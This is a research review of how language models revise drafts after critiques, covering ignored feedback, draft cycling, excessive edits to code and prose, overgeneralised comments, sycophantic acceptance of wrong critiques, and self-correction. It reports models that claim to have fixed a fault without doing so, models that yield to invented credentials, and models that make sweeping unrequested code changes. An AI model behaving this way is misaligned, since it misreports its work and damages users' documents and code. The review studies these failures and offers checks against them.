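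Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually needed more than one revision to get the length right. It solved 5.2% of the length tasks with its first draft, 32.4% after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four.

#### How much the text changes

In the length tasks, a reviser can make exactly the requested change in word count, change it by too little (under-correction), leave it the same even if the wording differs (no action), or change it by too much (over-correction). A large enough over-correction leaves the text further from the target length than it was before. For example, if a text is 20 words too long and the reviser cuts 45, it ends up 25 words too short.

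Haitong Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same texts with twelve requests to change the length, ranging from cutting 50 words to adding 50, and recorded each model's median change in word count for each request. A plot of the median change against the requested change gives the model's response curve, which would be a straight diagonal line for a perfect reviser. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to this. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B often left small requests undone, so its curve was flat in the middle. The curves had much the same shapes on a second set of texts, so they reflect stable tendencies of each model.

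Instruction tuning changed these behaviors in different ways. The last column of the next table is 100% minus the other two, so it may include a few edits that overshot the target by as much as the original had missed it.

| Model | Length unchanged | Further from the target | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | 46.2% | 51.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 5.8% | 21.1% | 73.1% |
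| Qwen3 8B, before instruction tuning | 35.9% | 47.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 49.8% | 14.2% | 36.0% |

Llama became far more responsive. Qwen mostly stopped making its outputs worse, but it also left the length unchanged in half of all cases. A model can therefore ignore a critique as a side effect of avoiding harmful changes elsewhere.

A model with a good response curve can still fail most tasks. Gemma's median edits were close to the requested size, but it solved only 29.6% of the length tasks because few of its edits were exactly the right size. The curves are also of little help in predicting edits in longer exchanges. Using each model's own curve instead of a common one cut the average error in predicting its later edits from 17.45 words to 15.54, but for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was more accurate.

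#### The same drafts, different revisers

Llama 3.1 8B kept its large lead in the length tasks when other models revised the same drafts. Pairs of models revised each other's drafts in 240 cases, and Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases when it started from its own drafts.

| Other model | Its success with its own drafts | Its success with Llama's drafts | Llama's success with its drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
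| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 17.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4% | 33.8% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 12.9% | 85.4% |

Llama's drafts helped the other models by 1 to 8 points. Having Llama revise the draft instead changed the result by 42 points or more. Llama did better with the other models' drafts than with its own. So when a revision keeps failing, switching to another reviser may help much more than a better draft, at least for requests like these.

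Success also depended on how the program worded its report. Llama succeeded on 83.3% of 60 cases with the standard report, 76.7% with a shorter one and 65.0% with a more structured one, although the feedback was correct in all three. Llama ranked above Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B with every wording.

### Going back to an earlier draft

In most failed runs, the model returned a text identical to one the program had already rejected.

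| | Length tasks | Word tasks | Sentence tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |
| Repeated an earlier draft at least once | 84.8% | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Ended with three identical drafts | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

A model that cycles between the same drafts can seem to be working on the problem to a reader who compares only the latest two versions, because each revision differs from the one before it. Suppose the target is 100 words. The model writes 104, is asked to cut four, writes 97, is asked to add three, and returns to the same 104-word text.

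Runs with more repetition early on were less likely to succeed later. The researchers looked at 6,274 length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions, and adjusted for each draft's distance from its target, how the model had edited so far and which model it was. The odds of success in the remaining revisions were about 5% as high for a run made up entirely of repeats as for one without any (95% interval: 2% to 13%). If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of success, a run of only repeats would have about a 4% chance.

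This is an association, and Haitong Jiang and colleagues don't claim that repetition causes the failure. Avoiding repeats isn't enough for success either. On the length tasks, Granite 3.3 8B kept producing new texts of the wrong length. In the first four revisions, it repeated an earlier draft only 6.8% of the time, compared with 67.1% for Qwen3 14B, but it solved even fewer cases (12.3% against 15.6%).

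More randomness and more rounds of revision did little here, as in *Feedback Friction*. The openly available models that the researchers ran themselves always chose the most probable next word. When three of them instead sampled at random on the same 60 cases, their success rates changed by at most five points. The researchers also continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B as the reviser, and 19 ran out of room in the prompt.

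### What happens when the conversation is removed

A model revising over a long exchange has all its failed drafts in its context along with the current one, which may make it more likely to copy them. One experiment tested this by taking runs in which the model had just repeated a draft and continuing each run twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback.

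| Length tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, full history | Llama 3.1 8B, history removed | GLM-4 9B, full history | GLM-4 9B, history removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually solved | 9 of 83 | 18 of 83 | 4 of 120 | 10 of 120 |

Without the history, the models were more likely to write something new at the next step, by 42.2 percentage points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM. Their edits were also more likely to go in the right direction, but most runs still failed. Llama's improvement from 9 to 18 successes is uncertain. Fourteen runs succeeded only without the history and five only with it, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

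On other tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse. Across 868 repeated drafts by three other models, the chance of writing something new changed by −60.6 to +36.0 points, depending on the model and the task. This is partly because, when a model returns its first draft unchanged, deleting the conversation recreates the exact prompt that led to the repeat. A model that always picks the most probable word will then repeat itself again. Excluding these cases reversed some of the negative effects. The rate of eventual success changed little in nearly all these comparisons, so a new conversation can lead a model to write something new without making it able to finish the task.

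### Why RefineBench gives a rosier picture

Claude Opus 4.1 met every criterion on 98.4% of RefineBench's problems after four guided revisions, while solvers on AIME stopped 15 to 25 points short. This may be because the critiques in these experiments leave very different amounts of work to the reviser.

| Experiment | What the critique supplies | What the reviser still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| RefineBench | Each requirement the last answer failed, phrased as a request | Write an answer that meets it |
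| *Feedback Friction* | The error and often the route to the answer, but not the answer | Work out the answer |
| *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* | Every violation, with the exact size of any error in length | Make exactly that change without breaking anything else |

A request to mention a particular legal rule contains most of the correction. A critique with the answer masked deliberately contains less, so a model can use all of it and still get a numerical answer wrong.

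A complete description of a fault helps only if the model can make the change it calls for. Weaker models did badly with word-count feedback, even though it left them nothing to diagnose. Models produce text in word fragments and don't automatically keep a running count of words, so adding a missing legal rule may be easier for them than removing exactly seven words.

The choice of models accounts for much of the remaining difference. The solvers named in *Feedback Friction* date from late 2024 and early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out after all of them. Llama 3.1 70B appears in two of the experiments, with similar results. It solved about 70% of RefineBench's problems under guidance and averaged 72.6% with the program's exact feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came as close to perfect on the program's tasks as the best models did on RefineBench. The AIME plateaus therefore can't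 be taken as a limit on current models.

The headline figures also have different denominators. RefineBench reports the share of all problems solved, while the 62.8% to 100% for resistance is a share of the failures that remained. A solver could answer 95% of the questions correctly and still have all its remaining failures labelled as resistance. To separate the effect of the critiques from that of the models, researchers would need to give one current model the same problems with the answer masked and unmasked.

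### How to spot an ignored critique

Yen and colleagues' labels put the share of revisions that satisfied none of the requests at 22%, so it is worth checking for them. These signs are more reliable than the model's own account:

- The passage you criticized is still there. Put the draft and the revision side by side, or use software that highlights the differences, and look at that passage first. If the tenant asked for the sum her flatmate owes, search for "£900".
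- The passage has new wording but the same fault. Restate the request as a question that has a definite answer, such as "Does the summary still mention that the landlord was rude?"
- The change goes the right way but stops short. When a request contains a number, count. A text that shrinks from 120 words to 112 looks shorter, but it isn't the 100 words you asked for.
- The revision matches an older version. Keep every version and compare the new one with all of them, since a model can alternate between two rejected drafts.
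- The model agrees with you and gives the same answer. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* nearly always claimed to understand, so "You're right, I've fixed that" is no evidence of a fix.

If the same fault survives two revisions, sending the same comment again is unlikely to help. Starting a new conversation with only the task, the latest draft and the comment may stop the repetition, but in the length tests it rarely led to a correct text. Supplying the missing words yourself or giving the draft to a different model is more likely to work.

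## Revisions that go too far: unrequested changes, overgeneralized comments and obedience to wrong critiques

A reviser can also fail by doing too much. Suppose the school's letter about the museum trip correctly gives the price as £12, and a colleague comments on the draft. The revision could go wrong in any of these ways:

- The reviser changes something the comment didn't mention. The colleague asks for a line about packed lunches, and the reviser adds it but also turns the friendly opening into a formal notice.
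- The reviser extends the comment to cases it wasn't meant for. The colleague finds the paragraph on the museum's history too long, and the reviser shortens the whole letter. Later in the same conversation, it also cuts a letter about nut allergies that needed its detail.
- The reviser obeys a mistaken comment. The colleague misremembers the price as £15, and the reviser changes it, although the booking form supplied with the task says £12.

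A grader can find the rewritten opening just by comparing the revision with the draft. But the grader has to know what the colleague meant to judge the shortened letter, and that the colleague was mistaken to catch the wrong price. Researchers have therefore mostly studied these failures separately.

### Unrequested changes to code

Excessive editing is easiest to measure in code, because a researcher who plants a bug in a working program knows the smallest repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Half of the repairs required changing only one token, such as `<` to `<=`. The models received no written critique, so the test measures restraint in editing separately from how models respond to critiques.

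The main measure is excess edit distance:

excess = *d*(revision, draft) − *d*(smallest repair, draft)

Here *d* is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. If a draft has 50 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, that repair has a distance of 0.02. A revision that replaces 11 tokens has a distance of 0.22 and an excess of 0.20.

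Frontier models averaged an excess of 0.195 when the prompt only asked for a fix. In one example, a one-line change was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Also asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points. The excess for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the request.

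Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 passing repairs with very large edits. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task anew instead of patching the fault. The most worrying are the 35% that changed what the function returned or how it affected other data, since other parts of a program may depend on that behavior. An annotator read 100 repairs with very large edits and found unnecessary changes in 82% of the clear cases. The other clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

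*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures precision, which is roughly the share of a model's edited lines that were needed for the repair. The table shows results on faults that span several lines, with one extra line allowed per fault. All the models were told to edit as little as possible.

| Model | Edits that were needed | Faults repaired | Programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
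| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 passed more tests than Claude Opus 4.7 but made many more unnecessary edits, so a ranking by tests alone would place the less careful reviser higher. On a set of single-line faults, removing the instruction to edit minimally lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision by 40 points. The instruction is worth including, but it didn't stop the unnecessary edits.

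More feedback didn't stop models from making unrequested changes. When they could retry after seeing failed tests and error messages, they repaired more faults, but their precision stayed the same or fell. A failed test gives the model a reason to change more code without encouraging it to preserve what already works.

For revisions made from reviewers' comments, graders can use a developer's own revision as the standard. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) uses one measure that requires all of the developer's edits but tolerates extra ones, and another that tolerates none. A revision that passes only the tolerant measure has followed the comment and changed something else as well. A third measure gives the size of the excess:

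relative edit error = (model's edits − developer's edits) / developer's edits

If the developer changed four lines and the model changed 12, the error is 2.

### Unrequested changes to prose

A problem in prose rarely has a single smallest fix, so much of the evidence comes from grammar correction, where annotators have marked the errors. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on sentences by learners and native speakers of English. Precision is the share of a model's edits that match the annotators' corrections, and recall is the share of those corrections that the model makes.

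When asked only to fix all errors, the models found many of them but also replaced correct words and polished the style. When also told to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, they left good text alone more often but missed more errors. Precision rose, while recall fell by 6 to 22 points. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 45.3% to 56.4% and recall fell from 46.9% to 27.6%.

The same kind of instruction helped on both counts in Zhu's code experiment. One likely reason is that a bug is either present or not, whereas the line between a grammatical error and an awkward phrase is unclear. Karpo and Chernodub argue that a request for minimal edits doesn't by itself establish which edits are allowed. Adding eight worked examples restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven models. A critique that identifies the faulty passage should help in the same way, because it specifies what the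 reviser may change.

Even with specific human feedback, a model may change more than it was asked to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had GPT-5 mini revise essays using experts' comments, then compared the results with human revisions of the same essays. The study converted each text into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured how far each revision was from the original. The model's revisions moved further than the human ones, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, and most of them moved in the same direction. These representations also change with wording, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model rewrites essays in a uniform way than that it changes their claims.

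#### When a small request needs several changes

A reviser that changes only the sentence the critic mentions can also be wrong. Suppose a letter about a school trip on Tuesday says "please return the form by Monday, the day before we leave". If the trip moves to Thursday, the reviser should change the day of the trip and correct the line about the form, but leave the price the same.

*EditPropBench* (2026) divides the sentences of a scientific manuscript into those that state a changed fact, those that depend on it, and the rest, which are protected. It measures the share of sentences in each of the first two groups that the reviser updated correctly, and the share of protected sentences that it damaged. This is fairer than edit distance alone, which would penalize a reviser for making necessary changes.

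#### Damage that builds up

Small unrequested changes can add up over a long series of edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with edits that can be undone. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, then merged the files again. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so any difference from it is damage the model introduced.

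After ten such pairs of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost about 25% of the documents' content on average. Gemini, the best of the 19 models, retained 96.8% after the first pair and 80.9% after the tenth. Four of the models did slightly worse when given file and programming tools. Python code was the exception to these losses, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

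These were ordinary instructions to reorganize documents, not critiques, and the score also falls if a model gets the requested edit wrong. The 25% is therefore not a direct estimate of unrequested changes in revision, but it is consistent with Yen and colleagues' experiment, where revisions seldom broke any given requirement but still broke at least one in many drafts.

### Comments applied too widely

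People often comment on one output but want later outputs to change too. "Don't use emojis when you write to my boss" applies to all future messages to the boss, but not to messages to other people. A model can follow this request in emails to the boss but apply it too broadly by also dropping emojis from messages to friends.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the term overgeneralization for applying a comment in situations where it wasn't meant to apply. Its dataset has 100 comments that apply only in some situations, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. One comment asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. It should affect a request to write a queue in Python, but not a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

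Their method, C3PO, trains the model on examples of where a comment applies and where it doesn't:

1. GPT-4 lists types of prompt to which the comment might apply and writes examples of each.
2. GPT-4 also writes "near-scope" prompts, which resemble these but shouldn't trigger the comment. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection.
3. The model answers all the prompts, then revises its answers to the in-scope ones so that they follow the comment.
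4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the revised in-scope answers to the originals, while keeping its original answers to everything else.

The training minimizes

*L* = *L*(prefer the revision, in scope) + λ₁ *L*(keep the original, unrelated) + λ₂ *L*(keep the original, near scope),

where each *L* on the right is a penalty for failing at the task in brackets, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects existing behaviour.

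The researchers tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The middle column of the table shows how much better the answers followed the comment than the original model's did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column shows how much the answers changed where the comment didn't apply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Following the comment where it applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
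|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about its scope first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO without the two "keep the original" terms | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

This method changed unrelated answers a great deal, even though the prompt told the model to apply the comment only where it was relevant. Asking the model to reason first about where the comment applied halved those changes, but also made the model follow the comment less where it did apply. C3PO reduced this adherence much less. Without examples of when not to apply the comment, however, the C3PO-trained model did badly on both measures.

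Some of C3PO's remaining 0.150 may be noise, because the score counts any difference from the original answer, in either direction, even if it is random. The results also depend on GPT-4, which judged most of the answers. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is a poor guide to how often current models overgeneralize. The experiment is more useful as a test design, because it includes cases where a comment seems to apply but doesn't, which are necessary for testing whether a reviser understood the comment's scope.

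### Obeying a mistaken critique

Sycophantic models side with users even when the users are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this tendency across commercial assistants. According to a summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), they traced it partly to human preference ratings that reward agreement. Preference training may therefore teach a model to accept critiques whether or not they are correct.

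In the FlipFlop experiment, an early test of this behaviour from 2023, models answered a question and then received a challenge such as "Are you sure?" According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Accuracy fell by much less than the share of answers reversed, so many of the reversed answers must have been wrong to begin with.

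#### FB-Bench

*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models improve faulty answers and stand by good ones after a user responds to them. It contains 591 conversations in Chinese, covering tasks such as mathematics, coding, translation and writing. Each has a question, a prepared answer and a user's response to that answer. The prepared answer is faulty in the error-correction cases and good in the response-maintenance cases.

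In one error-correction case, a monkey climbs three metres up a 20-metre tree each minute and then slides down two. The prepared answer says it needs 20 minutes to reach the top. The user asks whether the monkey still slides down after reaching the top, which hints at the right answer, 18 minutes. In a maintenance case, a puzzle states that D did not come first in a contest, and the prepared answer correctly puts D second. The user objects that D might be first.

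GPT-4o marked the new answers against a checklist for each case and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 27 models, followed by versions of Qwen and GPT-4o, all with overall scores above 70 out of 100. The four leading models all scored above 80 at correcting errors when the user gave a hint, but they did poorly at defending good answers against false information or invented credentials.

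Li and colleagues conclude that most models were about equally good at correcting and maintaining. That comparison is unreliable because a partial correction earns partial credit, while a maintenance case scores either zero or one. The maintenance cases also include unreasonable or unethical requests, which test whether a model refuses them rather than whether it recognizes a mistaken critique.

Even so, Phi-4 and InternLM3-8B were much better at keeping good answers than at correcting bad ones. GPT-4o was among the best at correcting errors overall but was much worse than the other leading models at keeping correct answers to reasoning problems.

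#### Newer evidence

A forceful tone can be enough to make a model give in, even without the apparent evidence of invented credentials. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test of 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." In the test, more aggressive challenges made a model more likely to give in.

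Sycophancy also persists in current models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with simulated users. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely too cold towards the user. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made coldness significantly more common in seven, and about half of these new failures were severe. An instruction against one failure can therefore cause the opposite one. The test covers general conversations, not revised drafts, so it doesn't show how often these models would obey a wrong critique.

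### Yielding and holding

A model that receives a critique can follow it or keep its draft, and the better choice depends on the critique.

| | Reviser yields | Reviser holds |
|---|---|---|
| Critique is right | Corrects the fault | Leaves the fault in place (an ignored critique) |
| Critique is wrong | Damages a sound draft (a sycophantic revision) | Keeps the sound draft |

A model can get a perfect result on correct critiques by accepting every critique, or on incorrect critiques by rejecting every one. To measure judgement, researchers therefore have to use the difference between how often the model accepts correct critiques and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

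*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often models change a wrong answer to a right one, which it calls "progressive" sycophancy, and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one, which it calls "regressive". In both conditions, the user supports the suggested answer with made-up evidence. A model can therefore reach the right answer by believing a fake citation, and may later accept a wrong answer for the same reason.

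#### Giving the reviser room to reason

In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) measured both rates in four small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether its answer was right or wrong. The challenge contained no evidence, so the model had to judge for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on 1,000 questions with different limits on the length of its reply.

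| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Gap between the rates | 3.9 points | 29.6 points |
| Change in overall accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

When the model could reason at greater length in its replies, it abandoned more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. Counting only the abandoned answers would have made longer replies seem to hurt its performance.

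*Not One Belief* reports a different result for short factual questions, where challenges without evidence made models abandon right answers but didn't help them correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A model can often find a mistake in its reasoning by going over it again, but more thought won't supply a fact it never learned. Lee's models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and could choose among four printed options.

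#### Why one score isn't enough

How much a reviser's willingness to yield helps depends on how often its critics are right. Let *q* be the share of critiques that are right, *c* the share of right critiques that lead to a correction, and *k* the share of wrong critiques that lead the reviser to damage a sound draft. The net gain per draft is then

gain = *q* × *c* − (1 − *q*) × *k*,

which is positive when *q* is greater than *k* / (*c* + *k*). This is Ook Lee's break-even rule, restated for critics of any reliability. In his experiment the user challenged every answer, so the challenge was right exactly as often as the first answer was wrong.

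Balanced accuracy, the measure that Bui uses, can give the same score to two revisers that differ in how readily they accept critiques. A hypothetical reviser that accepts 90% of right critiques and 50% of wrong ones scores 0.70, and so does one that accepts 50% of right critiques and 10% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is 40 points for both revisers.

| Per 100 critiques | Compliant reviser | Stubborn reviser |
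|---|---|---|
| Critic right 90% of the time | 81 drafts corrected, 5 damaged | 45 corrected, 1 damaged |
| Critic right 20% of the time | 18 drafts corrected, 40 damaged | 10 corrected, 8 damaged |

The compliant reviser is far better when the critic is an expert, but it does more harm than good when the critic is careless. An average such as FB-Bench's overall score can't distinguish the two revisers, and a measured gain in accuracy applies only to critics who are right about as often as those in the test. The table gives corrections and breakages equal weight, as balanced accuracy does.

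### Which remedies help

Some remedies only make the revising model less likely to change anything, including what it should change. Others help it make more right changes for the same number of wrong ones.

| Remedy | Effect on wanted changes | Effect on unwanted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for minimal edits, code | 2.3 points more programs pass | Excess distance falls from 0.195 to 0.131 | Better discrimination |
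| Asking for minimal edits, grammar | Recall falls by 6 to 22 points | Fewer unneeded edits | Mostly a shift |
| Longer replies, Qwen3-4B | Corrections rise from 12.3% to 43.2% | Abandoned right answers rise from 8.4% to 13.6% | Better discrimination |
| Steering, Qwen3-4B | Corrections fall from 13.8% to 1.5% | Abandoned right answers fall from 6.1% to 0% | A shift |
| C3PO instead of a comment in the prompt | Following falls from 0.677 to 0.563 | Change elsewhere falls from 0.503 to 0.150 | Better discrimination |

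Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour, in this case keeping its answer. It eliminated sycophantic changes in Qwen3-4B but also nearly all corrections, so accuracy stayed the same. Steering the model only when its first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but that requires perfect knowledge of which answers were right. Using the best available estimate instead raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, because the estimate didn't identify right answers reliably enough.

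A reviser's confidence only partly substitutes for that knowledge. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

In grammar correction, a model can generate several corrected versions of a sentence, and software can keep only the edits that appear in most of them. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that this reduces unnecessary edits. Requiring more agreement keeps only the edits the model makes most consistently, so the agreement threshold mainly controls the balance between correcting too much and too little.

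Training can produce a more lasting improvement. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding repairs that passed their tests. When they also penalized excess edits, the trained model passed more tests on unfamiliar types of bug (78.2% instead of 73.5%), and its excess distance fell from 0.189 to 0.050. Fine-tuning on examples of minimal repairs generalized much worse, with pass rates of 93.2% on familiar types of bug and 45.8% on unfamiliar ones.

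Critics can also help by giving the reviser something to check against the task, as a hint like the question about the monkey does, whereas "That's wrong!" only pressures it to change its answer. Someone who is unsure of a critique should therefore include the reason for it and ask the reviser to test that reason before changing anything.

### Checks before accepting a revision

1. Check the critique itself. If it cites a figure, a rule or an expert, look at the source, since false information and invented credentials misled even the best models in FB-Bench. In the school's case, that means opening the booking form before changing £12 to £15.
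2. Match every change to a request. Go through the differences between the draft and the revision and, for each one, name the request that called for it or the request that made it necessary. Restore whatever is left over, unless you would have asked for it yourself.
3. Look for consequences that the reviser missed. Search the text for other mentions of a changed date, name or number.
4. Test the limits of the comment. If it concerned one paragraph, read a different paragraph to see whether the reviser applied it there as well. If you continue the conversation with a new task, check that the old comment hasn't carried over.
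5. Compare the revision with the first sound version as well as the latest one. After several rounds, each step can look harmless even though the text has lost a good deal. A short list of facts that must survive makes this quicker.
6. In code, read any new checks and fallbacks, and confirm that the function still returns the same kind of result. Passing tests won't settle this, because many oversized repairs passed them too.
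7. Don't treat an apology as a verdict on the critique. One model in Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.
8. If you can't verify the critique, test the reviser. In a copy of the conversation, object just as firmly to something you know is correct. If the reviser gives way there too, its agreement with your original critique tells you very little.

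## Revising without an outside critique: when self-correction helps and when it does not

Self-correction begins without a known error to fix, so in each round the model may correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round of self-correction, accuracy is

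*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Here *a*(1 − *b*) is the share of right answers that survive, and (1 − *a*)*f* is the share that the model has newly put right. Subtracting the original accuracy, *a*, leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, so self-correction helps only if

(1 − *a*)*f* > *ab*.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it revises, it fixes 20% of its wrong answers, a gain of four. If it also spoils 5% of its right answers, it loses four and accuracy stays at 80%. If it spoils 10%, it loses eight and accuracy falls to 76%, even though the model was twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

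The more accurate a model's first answers are, the harder it is for revision to improve accuracy. Revision breaks even when *f*, the share of wrong answers it fixes, equals *b*, the share of right answers it makes wrong, multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the initial accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 when initial accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95%, a model that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer.

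The condition can be rearranged as *a* < *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is the same as Ook Lee's break-even rule for yielding to critics. A given reviser helps only when initial accuracy is below this fraction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant from round to round, in which case repeated revision moves accuracy towards the same fraction wherever it starts. With *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the fraction is 67%, so a model that starts at 80% falls to 76%, then 73%, and keeps falling towards 67%. Real rates probably change as the model uses up the easy corrections, but the calculation shows why repeated revision can do harm.

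### What happens without the correct answers

The best-known negative results come from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems, and the researchers suspected the gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds.

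| Model and task | First answer | With correct answers as a guide | Without them, one round | Without them, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
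| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |

In the guided condition, the researchers stopped as soon as an answer was right. That forces *b* to zero, so accuracy can't fall, and as with GPQA, guessing can raise it. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so after a wrong answer, two more guesses would find the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table. The guided condition also requires the correct answers, and a user who had them wouldn't need the model.

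GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA may be partly due to the prompt, which told it to "find problems with your answer". The wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a model told to find a problem can easily switch to one of them. More neutral wording reduced the harm but did not produce a benefit. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

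Overall accuracy doesn't show how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Reitich worked out the possible numbers for GPT-4, whose right answers on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 fixed between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. These results are therefore good evidence that it spoiled too many right answers, but no evidence about how well it fixed wrong ones.

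Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from poor initial prompts. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly say to include all of them, but the critique step did. When the researchers repeated the experiment, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the initial prompt, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

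They also compared debate with voting on GSM8K. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticized each other's solutions for two rounds generated nine responses in total and reached 83.0%. Taking the most common answer from nine independent responses, a method called self-consistency, reached 88.2%.

### The conditions that a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find three conditions under which revision worked.

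- Checking the answer is much easier than producing it. A list of politicians born in New York is hard to compile from memory, but a model can check each name with a separate question.
- Reliable outside information is available, for instance from a search engine or from running the code.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or to revise, usually with a large set of examples. Several of the projects used more than 100,000.

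They argue that the main limit is feedback, since models could usually revise well from reliable feedback but couldn't produce it themselves. This fits the RefineBench results, where scores barely changed without a critique and rose sharply with one.

Much of the survey by Kamoi and colleagues concerns comparisons that unfairly favour self-correction. They criticize experiments that use the correct answers, as well as those that start from a needlessly bad draft. Some Self-Refine experiments included mistaken examples in the prompt for the first answer but correct ones in the prompt for the revision. Studies of harmful text often asked for harmless text only at the revision stage. Other studies gave the model a search engine for revising but not for answering, or trained the reviser more thoroughly than the model that wrote the draft.

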